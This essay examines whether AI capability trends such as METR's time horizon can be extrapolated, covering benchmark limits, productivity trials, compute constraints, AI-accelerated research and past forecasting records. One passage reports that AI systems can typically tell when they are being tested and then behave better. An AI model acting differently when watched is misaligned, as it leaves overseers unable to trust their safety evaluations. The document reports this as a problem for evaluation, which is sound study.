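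The measure fails in some fields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so a video's length is a weak guide to how hard the questions are. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether an AI system could do it. The study also included no benchmark for most of the key skills in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR adds that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make overall AI progress look faster than it is.

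### Clean tasks and messy ones

Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: the tasks are scored automatically, none involve working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that in a real workplace it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change halfway, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

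The suite's times also come from people new to each project. METR's own engineers did some jobs on METR's code about ten times as fast as outside contractors, so a task that counts as eight hours in the suite could take less than an hour for the person who would normally do it.

METR's studies of real code suggest that success on clean tasks is related to success on messy ones, though with a large gap between the two. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, which would follow only if the two kinds of success were unrelated.

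METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model passed the original programmers' automatic tests 38% of the time, roughly what its one-hour time horizon would predict for tasks of that length. The researchers then read 15 of its attempts and found none ready to use, including the four that had passed every test, because they lacked documentation or tests of their own or had other quality problems. The researchers guessed that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of those four, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on the tasks.

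In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, to review 296 changes written by five AI models. The maintainers did not know which changes came from AI. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. The adjusted rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' scores on the automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

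If that gap is growing, test scores exaggerate the rate of progress as well as its level, whereas a constant gap would delay each milestone without changing the trend. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR calls this weak evidence. The difference shrinks and loses statistical significance if the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time. METR also gave the models a single attempt, without the feedback that human programmers usually get, and suspects that better instructions could fix many of the faults.

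One explanation for the gap is that developers can more easily train models to pass automatic tests than to write code that colleagues want to maintain. The newest models still show a gap of this kind. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November 2026 update.

### People working with AI

A score for AI working alone does not show how much it helps a person. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers expected AI to speed them up, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The best models then had time horizons of one to two hours, and the tasks took about two hours on average, so someone looking only at time horizons would have predicted a large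 saving.

The result was soon outdated. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because the trial tended to lose the people and tasks that gained most from AI. More developers refused to take part, since they would have had to do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others.

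Later evidence suggests a larger effect, at least inside AI companies. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output there. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Still, the 19% slowdown that sceptics cite was measured on systems that are now well over a year old, so it may not describe today's AI.

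### From capability to danger

A capability score does not measure how dangerous AI will be, which is what a funder choosing between present and future harms wants to know. How often a system needs to succeed depends on who is using it and for what. A hospital could not rely on an AI system that succeeded one time in 20, but a criminal who can attack many organisations cheaply might be satisfied with it. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The 50% time horizon can therefore overstate how useful a system is to the hospital and understate how dangerous it is in the criminal's hands.

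Repeated attempts on a single target would help the criminal much less. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI system tried the same task several times, it either always succeeded or always failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. A failed break-in can also alert the defenders.

Two copies of one model have the same score, but their risks differ if a company restricts one to vetted researchers and anyone can download the other. The risk also depends on how people deploy the system. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to approve can do less damage than one that holds the bank passwords. Defences matter too, since a company can use the same AI to find and repair flaws in its software before an attacker exploits them. Weak systems can also do serious harm. A mistaken face-recognition match hurt Porcha Woodruff because the police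 acted on it and arrested her.

When an AI system acts on its own, the danger also depends on what it tends to do with its abilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes early work on testing whether AI systems would take catastrophic actions, separately from whether they could. Such tests are hard to trust because AI systems can typically tell when someone is testing them, and then behave better.

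## Can anyone tell whether the trend will continue?

The argument for using trends to set priorities assumes that AI capabilities will keep improving as they have so far. The shape of the past trend is little help in checking that assumption. The causes of the improvement are more useful, but AI companies keep much of the best evidence about them private.

### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

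Suppose the best AI system's time horizon is one hour today and doubles every four months, about the rate METR has measured for models since 2023. The table compares this exponential with two sigmoids, with ceilings of 1,000 and 100 hours.

| Months from now | Exponential (hours) | Ceiling of 1,000 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 24 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
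| 36 | 512 | 339 | 84 |

After a year, even the lower sigmoid is only about 6% below the exponential, which is far less than the measurement error in METR's estimates.

The gap stays small for so long because a sigmoid slows only in proportion to how much of its ceiling it has used up:

growth rate = r × (1 − h/L)

Here h is the current horizon, L is the ceiling and r is the growth rate far below the ceiling. When the horizon reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 90% of r, so the doubling time has risen only from 4 months to about 4.4. At half the ceiling, the doubling time is 8 months and the curve reaches its inflection point, where it stops getting steeper. The 100-hour sigmoid reaches a tenth of its ceiling after about 14 months and half of it after about 26. The slowdown would therefore take roughly a year to go from barely visible to obvious.

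*Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) came to a similar conclusion about epidemics during the first wave of the coronavirus. It found that nobody can calculate with certainty when an epidemic will turn until it has turned. Forecasts are reliable for a short time, and then the possible paths diverge extremely fast. AI forecasters are in a worse position than epidemiologists, because epidemiologists know roughly how many people there are to infect, while nobody knows what would set the ceiling for a time horizon.

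Being sure that there is no ceiling would not help a planner much either, because over three years the doubling time can matter more than whether the curve eventually bends. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, growth over that period would be about 35-fold instead of 512-fold. The slower exponential would reach only about 35 hours, compared with 84 hours for the sigmoid with the 100-hour ceiling.

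### A sigmoid fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that the trend had already started to flatten. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, that had each been the best of their time. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025. They offered it as a plausible alternative to METR's exponential trend line and accepted that exponential growth might well continue.

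Their sigmoid fitted the data much more closely, with an average squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. But as they acknowledge, the comparison is not fair, because METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while they minimised errors in the horizon itself. On their measure, missing a three-hour horizon by 10% counts as much as missing an 18-minute one by 100%. The last few models therefore largely determined the sigmoid, and the earlier growth from two seconds to several minutes had little effect on it. They also tested both curves only on the data used to fit them.

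They then built a second model, in which a system's overall ability is the product of its base ability and its reasoning ability. Base ability comes from the system's size, data and ordinary training. Reasoning ability comes from training the system to work through problems step by step. If each follows its own sigmoid, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning ability would do so in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

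The second model's structure matters more than its dates. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of sigmoids with staggered inflection points keeps rising steeply until the last one bends, and then levels off. A long run of exponential growth could therefore be a series of separate advances, each taking over as the previous one runs out. On that view, anyone who extends METR's line assumes that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain the trend. Scott Alexander describes a precedent from aircraft in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. The airspeed record climbed through several generations of engine, each replaced by a better one when it reached its limit. The record stopped rising at about 3,500 km/h, when nobody was willing to pay for the next generation.

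The simpler sigmoid soon failed. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, and the best models of June 2025 had horizons of a little under two hours, so the ceiling must have been around four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, had already scored 4 hours 49 minutes. That score alone was weak evidence, since the upper end of its range was over 20 hours, according to The Decoder. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. Part of the rise came from METR's newer tasks, which had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, but undoing a 55% increase would still leave Opus 4.6 at nearly eight hours.

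The seven-month exponential was also too low for the new models. Extended from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, it predicts about five hours for February 2026.

These results refute one proposed ceiling, but there could still be a higher one. They do not show whether the two-part model is right, because it predicted no flattening until the middle of 2026. By then, the best AI models had become too capable for METR's tasks to measure.

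### Lindy's law

Alexander published his essay in May 2026 in reply to people who answer every forecast of AI progress by saying that all exponentials become sigmoids. He agrees, but says forecasters keep predicting too early that a trend will level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that countries' falling birth rates were about to level off, but they kept falling. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that the amount of solar power added each year would stop growing, but it kept growing. Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

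He then gives sceptics a choice. They can explain what drives AI progress and why it will stop, or they can admit that they don't know and use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. The formula behind it is:

chance of lasting at least Y times its present age = 1 / (1 + Y)

Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old, so it had an even chance of lasting another seven. The chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 1/(1 + 2/7), or 22%.

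The usual argument for the formula is that if you come across a process at a random moment, you are as likely to be in the first half of its life as in the second, so half the time it has more ahead of it than behind it. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that this works only for a process whose age you do not know. Once you learn the age, you should ask how long things of that kind usually last and rule out any lifespan shorter than that age. J. Richard Gott, who made the formula famous, was 46 in 1993. Caves's earlier paper, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, points out that the formula gave him a one-in-three chance of living past 139.

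Caves concludes that people should use the rule only for things with no identifiable time scale. AI progress has several identifiable time scales, such as the years it takes to build a power station and the number of times spending can double before the money runs out. Alexander also says that understanding the process is better than using the rule, and offers the rule only to people who claim not to understand the process.

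The answer also depends on when the trend began. Alexander says that the expected time until a trend changes shape should equal the time since its last change. Epoch AI's tests suggest that the last change came with the first reasoning models, in September 2024. As of May 2026, 20 months later, the same formula gives a 55% chance of another change within two years. The formula does not distinguish between a speed-up and a slowdown. Even with the 2019 date, its 95% range for how much longer the trend will last runs from about nine weeks to 273 years.

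In a companion essay, Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies the rule to breakthroughs, which Ge and colleagues' model depends on. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gave a 25% chance of an equally important invention within three years. He expects the growing number of researchers to offset the tendency for the easiest discoveries to come first.

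There is also some direct evidence. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) note that reasoning models made large gains mostly without bigger training runs. They infer that other clever techniques remain to be found, and that continued improvement is more likely than a plateau. One recent success makes another more plausible, but doesn't help much in predicting when it will come.

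### Computing power and the money to buy it

AI developers have raised the computing power they use, or compute, exponentially over the same years in which time horizons grew. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if that stopped. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on the compute used to train it, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Both sources of progress therefore depend on the same input, and the model reduces to

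growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon's logarithm, and a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

They checked the idea on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Within each family, the horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line on logarithmic scales, over about four orders of magnitude. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and they call the evidence limited.

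They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which its compute grows more slowly from about 2028. An AI system that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as a simple extrapolation predicts. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed the most because more of the progress towards them has to happen during the slowdown. These dates are too late if the recent, shorter doubling times last, but a slowdown in compute would still delay the harder milestones most.

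Whether compute keeps growing depends heavily on money, and more revenue pays for more compute. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But part of that acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger share of the total. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the average growth rate would have risen even if neither company had sped up.

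Growth like that strains any source of finance. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue that grew tenfold a year would take in $10 trillion a year after three years, about a third of what the United States economy produces annually. Developers must also commit to data centres before they know what the models will earn. If revenue disappoints investors and lenders, construction will slow even if the research is going well.

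Energy and equipment impose slower limits. New chip factories cost billions of dollars, and power stations take years to build. Most of the plants that will matter in the next two or three years are already under construction or on order, so that period is easier to forecast than the rest of the decade.

It is harder to judge whether a shortage of data will slow the trend. People have written a finite amount of text, but developers have repeatedly found ways around the shortage, for example by training models on material that other models generate. Alexander admits he doesn't know how long they can keep doing this.

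Joel Becker, a METR researcher and one of Whitfill's co-authors, treats a straight line on a logarithmic chart as a useful default because such lines have held through large changes of scale. According to AI Engineer's account of a talk he gave, he also thinks the trend could break in either direction. Slower growth in inputs could flatten the line. An invention as important as the transformer could steepen it, as could a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without needing much more hardware. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute is the only input to research, which rules out this last possibility.

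### AI systems that speed up AI research

METR examined that possibility at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They received benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training and compute, and conducted about 15 interviews with key employees.

The researchers' main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering their other evidence, the researchers judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

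That range is wide enough to disrupt any plan. If scores on Anthropic's index track doublings of the time horizon the way scores on Epoch AI's index do, and the earlier doubling time was four months, the range has the following consequences over a single year.

| Speed-up | New doubling time | Growth in time horizon over a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 1.3 times | 3.1 months | 15-fold |
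| 2 times | 2 months | 64-fold |
| 3 times | 1.3 months | 512-fold |

Outsiders would have had trouble seeing the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times speed-up Anthropic had reported earlier because it includes models the company had not released. The newsletter thezvi, which quotes the study at length, adds that the released models alone could look like a single jump followed by progress at the old pace. A public capability trend can therefore lag months behind what a laboratory already has.

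METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, but stressed that this number was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The finding about compute fits poorly with Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which progress is proportional to compute, but does not quite contradict it, because the model also includes the compute that researchers use for experiments, and METR's statement covers only training.

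Anthropic's employees believed that AI helped them far more than this. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. METR gave these answers little weight. If they were even roughly right, something else must have slowed the company down, because its models improved only about twice as fast. Researchers who write code faster may still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

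METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But it was not confident about this, since its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Not wanting to speed up other developers is a fair reason for a safety-minded company to give, but the cuts leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the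 things that would show whether the acceleration can last.

METR also lists ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen further just before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much a new model could do in practice. All the evidence comes from one company.

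### Diminishing returns

*Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2024), gives the most detailed case for expecting progress to slow. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. For example, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that using AI systems as researchers would not solve this problem, because the difficulty comes from the discoveries that remain, regardless of who is looking for them.

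Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes infinitely fast but the last tenth can't speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance. He challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared the following year, does grow exponentially, though partly because it is measured in hours. The Epoch index fits his pattern well, since it rises linearly while compute grows exponentially.

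His example of Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, can support either side. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold, but the doublings continued because the industry put far more people and money into research. So exponential growth can last four decades despite diminishing returns, as long as the inputs keep growing. If AI systems can do research, they could supply much more labour.

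In Whitfill and colleagues' model, whether that labour would be enough depends on how many times algorithms double in efficiency, in the long run, for each doubling of research input. If each doubling in efficiency also doubles the amount of research that AI systems do, a number above 1 means that each round of improvement is bigger than the last, so progress accelerates by itself. The rounds get smaller if the number is below 1.

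An appendix to their paper quotes an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, with labour accounting for roughly two-thirds of the research input and compute for the rest. If AI labour grew but compute did not, the effective ratio would be about 0.64 and the loop would fade. These estimates come from one company's recent history with human researchers, and a moderate error could mean the true ratio is above 1. A fading loop can also speed up research for a while, so METR's finding does not show whether Anthropic's ratio is above or below 1.

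Thorstad argues against sustained, accelerating growth that ends in machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which is a much stronger claim than a planner needs. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument gives little reason to rule out another three years of the present trend, which might be enough to make some future harms possible. METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the dependence on compute, but most of those on the project changed their minds. Thorstad's argument is stronger against forecasts that run for decades, since even small losses in research productivity add up over many rounds of improvement.

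### Slowing down on purpose

AI developers also choose how fast to go. On 12 September 2026, while METR was still working on its study, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay asking the industry to "slow the pace" of improving its models so that safety measures could catch up. KSL reports that he also wanted outside evaluators to work inside the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call for a voluntary slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and US President Donald Trump opposed it.

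Some critics accused Anthropic of contradicting itself when METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before. But the study ended less than seven weeks after Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether the essay had any effect. The incentives do work against restraint, because a company that slows down alone may lose customers and investors to competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

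If laboratories or governments slow AI development because they believe the forecasts, time horizons will fall below the trend line, which is fitted to past scores and doesn't account for such a decision. The forecasts will then look wrong, even if they correctly described what would have happened had nobody acted on them. Epidemic forecasts have the same problem, since people stay at home when they hear that cases are doubling.

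## How have earlier extrapolations turned out?

People have extrapolated technological trends for decades, and some have checked the results. The most systematic check covers technology in general. The record for AI is shorter and has more gaps, and forecasters often graded their own predictions.

### The costs of 53 technologies

Many products besides computer chips have become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested how well such trends predict later costs. They collected yearly figures for 66 technologies, from transistors to polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For every possible past date, they averaged the previous five yearly changes and extended that average up to 20 years ahead, which gave them more than 6,000 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

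In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the cost resumes its usual fall from a higher starting point. If a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and looks t years ahead, the expected squared error is roughly

squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock. The first term, t, comes from the shocks that accumulate before the forecast date, and no amount of past data can remove it. The second, t²/m, comes from misjudging the slope of the trend. More data reduces that mistake, but its effect grows the further the line extends. The two terms are equal when someone forecasts as far ahead as the data reach back.

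Solar panels cost 82 cents per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly price changes (m = 33), with an average fall of about 10% a year and a K of 0.15. A forecast to 2030 looks 17 years ahead (t = 17), so t + t²/m is 17 + 289/33, or about 26. Multiplying its square root, 5.1, by K gives a typical error of 0.76 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 2.1 in either direction. The central forecast is 15 cents, and the price should have about a two-thirds chance of falling between 7 and 32 cents.

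The real forecasts missed by more than that. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, which roughly doubles the squared error. With that correction, the typical error for solar panels is a factor of about 2.8, and there is a 5% chance that they will cost more in 2030 than they did in 2013. The errors still grew with time much as the formula predicts. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. On average, progress was slightly slower than forecasts made more than 11 years ahead, but few of the records are long enough to test this.

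These results probably make extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies by looking at each complete record, but a forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. One of the 13 technologies they dropped was nuclear power, which became more expensive. Forecasts of AI capability probably need wider margins than forecasts of cost. Capability, unlike cost, has no natural unit. It is also improving very fast, and the technologies in the study that improved fastest had the largest shocks.

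Using a second method of extrapolation protects against error less than it seems to. Wright's law predicts a product's cost from the number made so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up study, found that predictions based on production and predictions based on the date usually had errors of the same sign and similar size. Extrapolations of METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index could likewise agree and both be wrong.

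METR's trend goes back to 2019, so m is about seven. For a forecast three years ahead, t + t²/m is 4.3. A forecaster who uses only the last two years, because progress seems to have sped up, gets 7.5. Farmer and Lafond found that their forecasts improved as they used more years of data, which counts against relying on the newest part of a trend. But their formula assumes that the underlying rate of progress is constant, and in 2026 one careful forecaster got it wrong by relying on the older data.

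### Forecasts that were too slow

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon any AI model would reach by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20. Progress seemed to have sped up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours, and gave a 60% chance of 15 to 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

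METR's estimate of 16 hours by May already makes the forecast of 24 hours for December look low. Extending the four-month doubling time that METR had measured for models since 2023 would have given about 50 hours. The sigmoid with a ceiling of about four hours had also been too low.

A forecasting contest produced a larger miss. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years, as he recalls in Bounded Regret's *AI forecasting two years in*. One benchmark was MATH, a set of mathematics contest problems on which the best score was then about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best score was 50.3%. One competitor, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, complained that the contest's software had limited how much uncertainty he could express. He thought 50.3%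 would very likely have been above the 95th percentile of his forecast even without that limit.

The forecasters had very little trend to extend, since only a couple of models had been tested on the problems. No one had yet tested models on MATH by having them write out their reasoning step by step, which later raised scores a great deal. The experts Steinhardt asked also underestimated progress. Progress fell short of the forecasts on only one benchmark, which tested robustness by measuring whether image-recognition systems could withstand pictures altered to fool them. That result would have disappointed anyone who expected better models to be safer as well.

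### Forecasts that were too fast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years have passed, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. Hinton later said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

His remark combined a forecast about a skill with advice about a profession. Radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, perform procedures and discuss results with other doctors, so AI could beat them at reading images without replacing them. Following the advice would have been harmful because radiologists take about a decade to train. A country that stopped training them in 2016 would now be missing the specialists who would otherwise be about to qualify.

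Dario Amodei's best-known miss was smaller. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Even his own company had not reached 90% by the first deadline. According to Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode recorded in July 2026, Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of its code. Amodei was right about the direction, but his timing was off by at least several months for one of the world's heaviest users of AI, and by more for programmers in general. The share of code is also a weak measure of how much work AI has taken over, because people still decide what to build and review the result.

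### Mixed results

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted in a September 2025 blog post that models would be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. Opus 4.6 passed that mark in February on METR's measure of time horizon at 50% reliability. At 80% reliability, even Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of only four hours, so whether the prediction came true depends on how reliable a model must be to count as "able".

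He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026. He drew on GDPval, an OpenAI test in which professionals compare single pieces of AI work, such as a report or a spreadsheet, with a human expert's. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of these comparisons, so on that test the prediction came true a year early. The prediction looks less accurate for longer assignments with messier material. Wiblin describes a new benchmark of month-long projects in fields such as product management, on which the best model of mid-2026 completed everything required only about 3% of the time.

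The most detailed forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research during 2027, and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later, so slower progress than the scenario describes could still match what they believed.

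The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. It estimates the pace of real progress relative to the scenario for each quantitative prediction, and finds that progress overall was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
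| OpenAI's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding tasks done with 80% success | a published curve | 66% of the curve's pace |

The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. The published curve for coding tasks also contained an error. Measured against a typical fast trajectory from the authors' own model, the pace for coding was 104%.

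Taken at face value, a pace of 65% delays later dates more than earlier ones. The start of 2027 was 21 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeover of research would start at the end of 2027. The end of the scenario would move from late 2027 to the middle of 2029.

The same group raised the figure to between 70% and 90% in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Part of the increase may come from the group no longer grading older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had fallen well short. Some items that had lagged also caught up. In a reply quoted by Second Thoughts, one author said company valuations, which had moved at 44% of the expected pace in February, were now about on trend. The scenario's account of mid-2026 was less accurate. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort, AI companies were less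 secure than the scenario assumed, and the chosen survey showed no rise in public concern about AI. The group called the last of these its biggest error.

In the next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which followed METR's study of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. That put this part of the scenario five months ahead of schedule, though AI's help with research had been one of the items furthest behind in both earlier gradings. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance.

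Both AI capabilities and the way the group measured them had changed between grades. The earlier grades used the group's own estimates, while the new one used METR's very uncertain figure. The forecast looked too fast in February and five months too slow in November, but these grades don't establish that it was wrong in either direction. They also don't settle whether anyone should base decisions on the group's model.

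### Do test scores beat forecasts while society lags behind?

MATH scores and the time horizon rose faster than people expected, while radiologists and programmers kept more of their work than Hinton and Amodei expected. This suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate how quickly test scores will rise and overestimate how quickly AI will affect work and society. But the pattern could reflect who made the forecasts rather than what they were predicting. Steinhardt's contestants gave probabilities and competed for prizes, whereas Hinton and Amodei were making public remarks, and Amodei runs a company that benefits when people expect a lot from AI.

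A better test is to ask the same people about both. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts for the end of the year with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
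| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (finding security flaws) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

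These results weaken the case for the rule. On the five benchmarks, the median forecast was almost exact twice, too low twice and too high once. Of the forecasts for the two measures of wider effects, one was too high and the other too low. The revenue forecast used an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the miss. Several forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, still far below the result.

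The participants were not typical, since half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. That half made more aggressive benchmark forecasts, but the people with later dates were very slightly more accurate. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about what those scores will lead to.

The forecasters also underrated one danger. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' potential to help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons from medium to high, and it did. That alone is weak evidence of bad judgement, but many of them had argued that AI would not be able to give non-experts meaningful help, which Epoch AI considers wrong.

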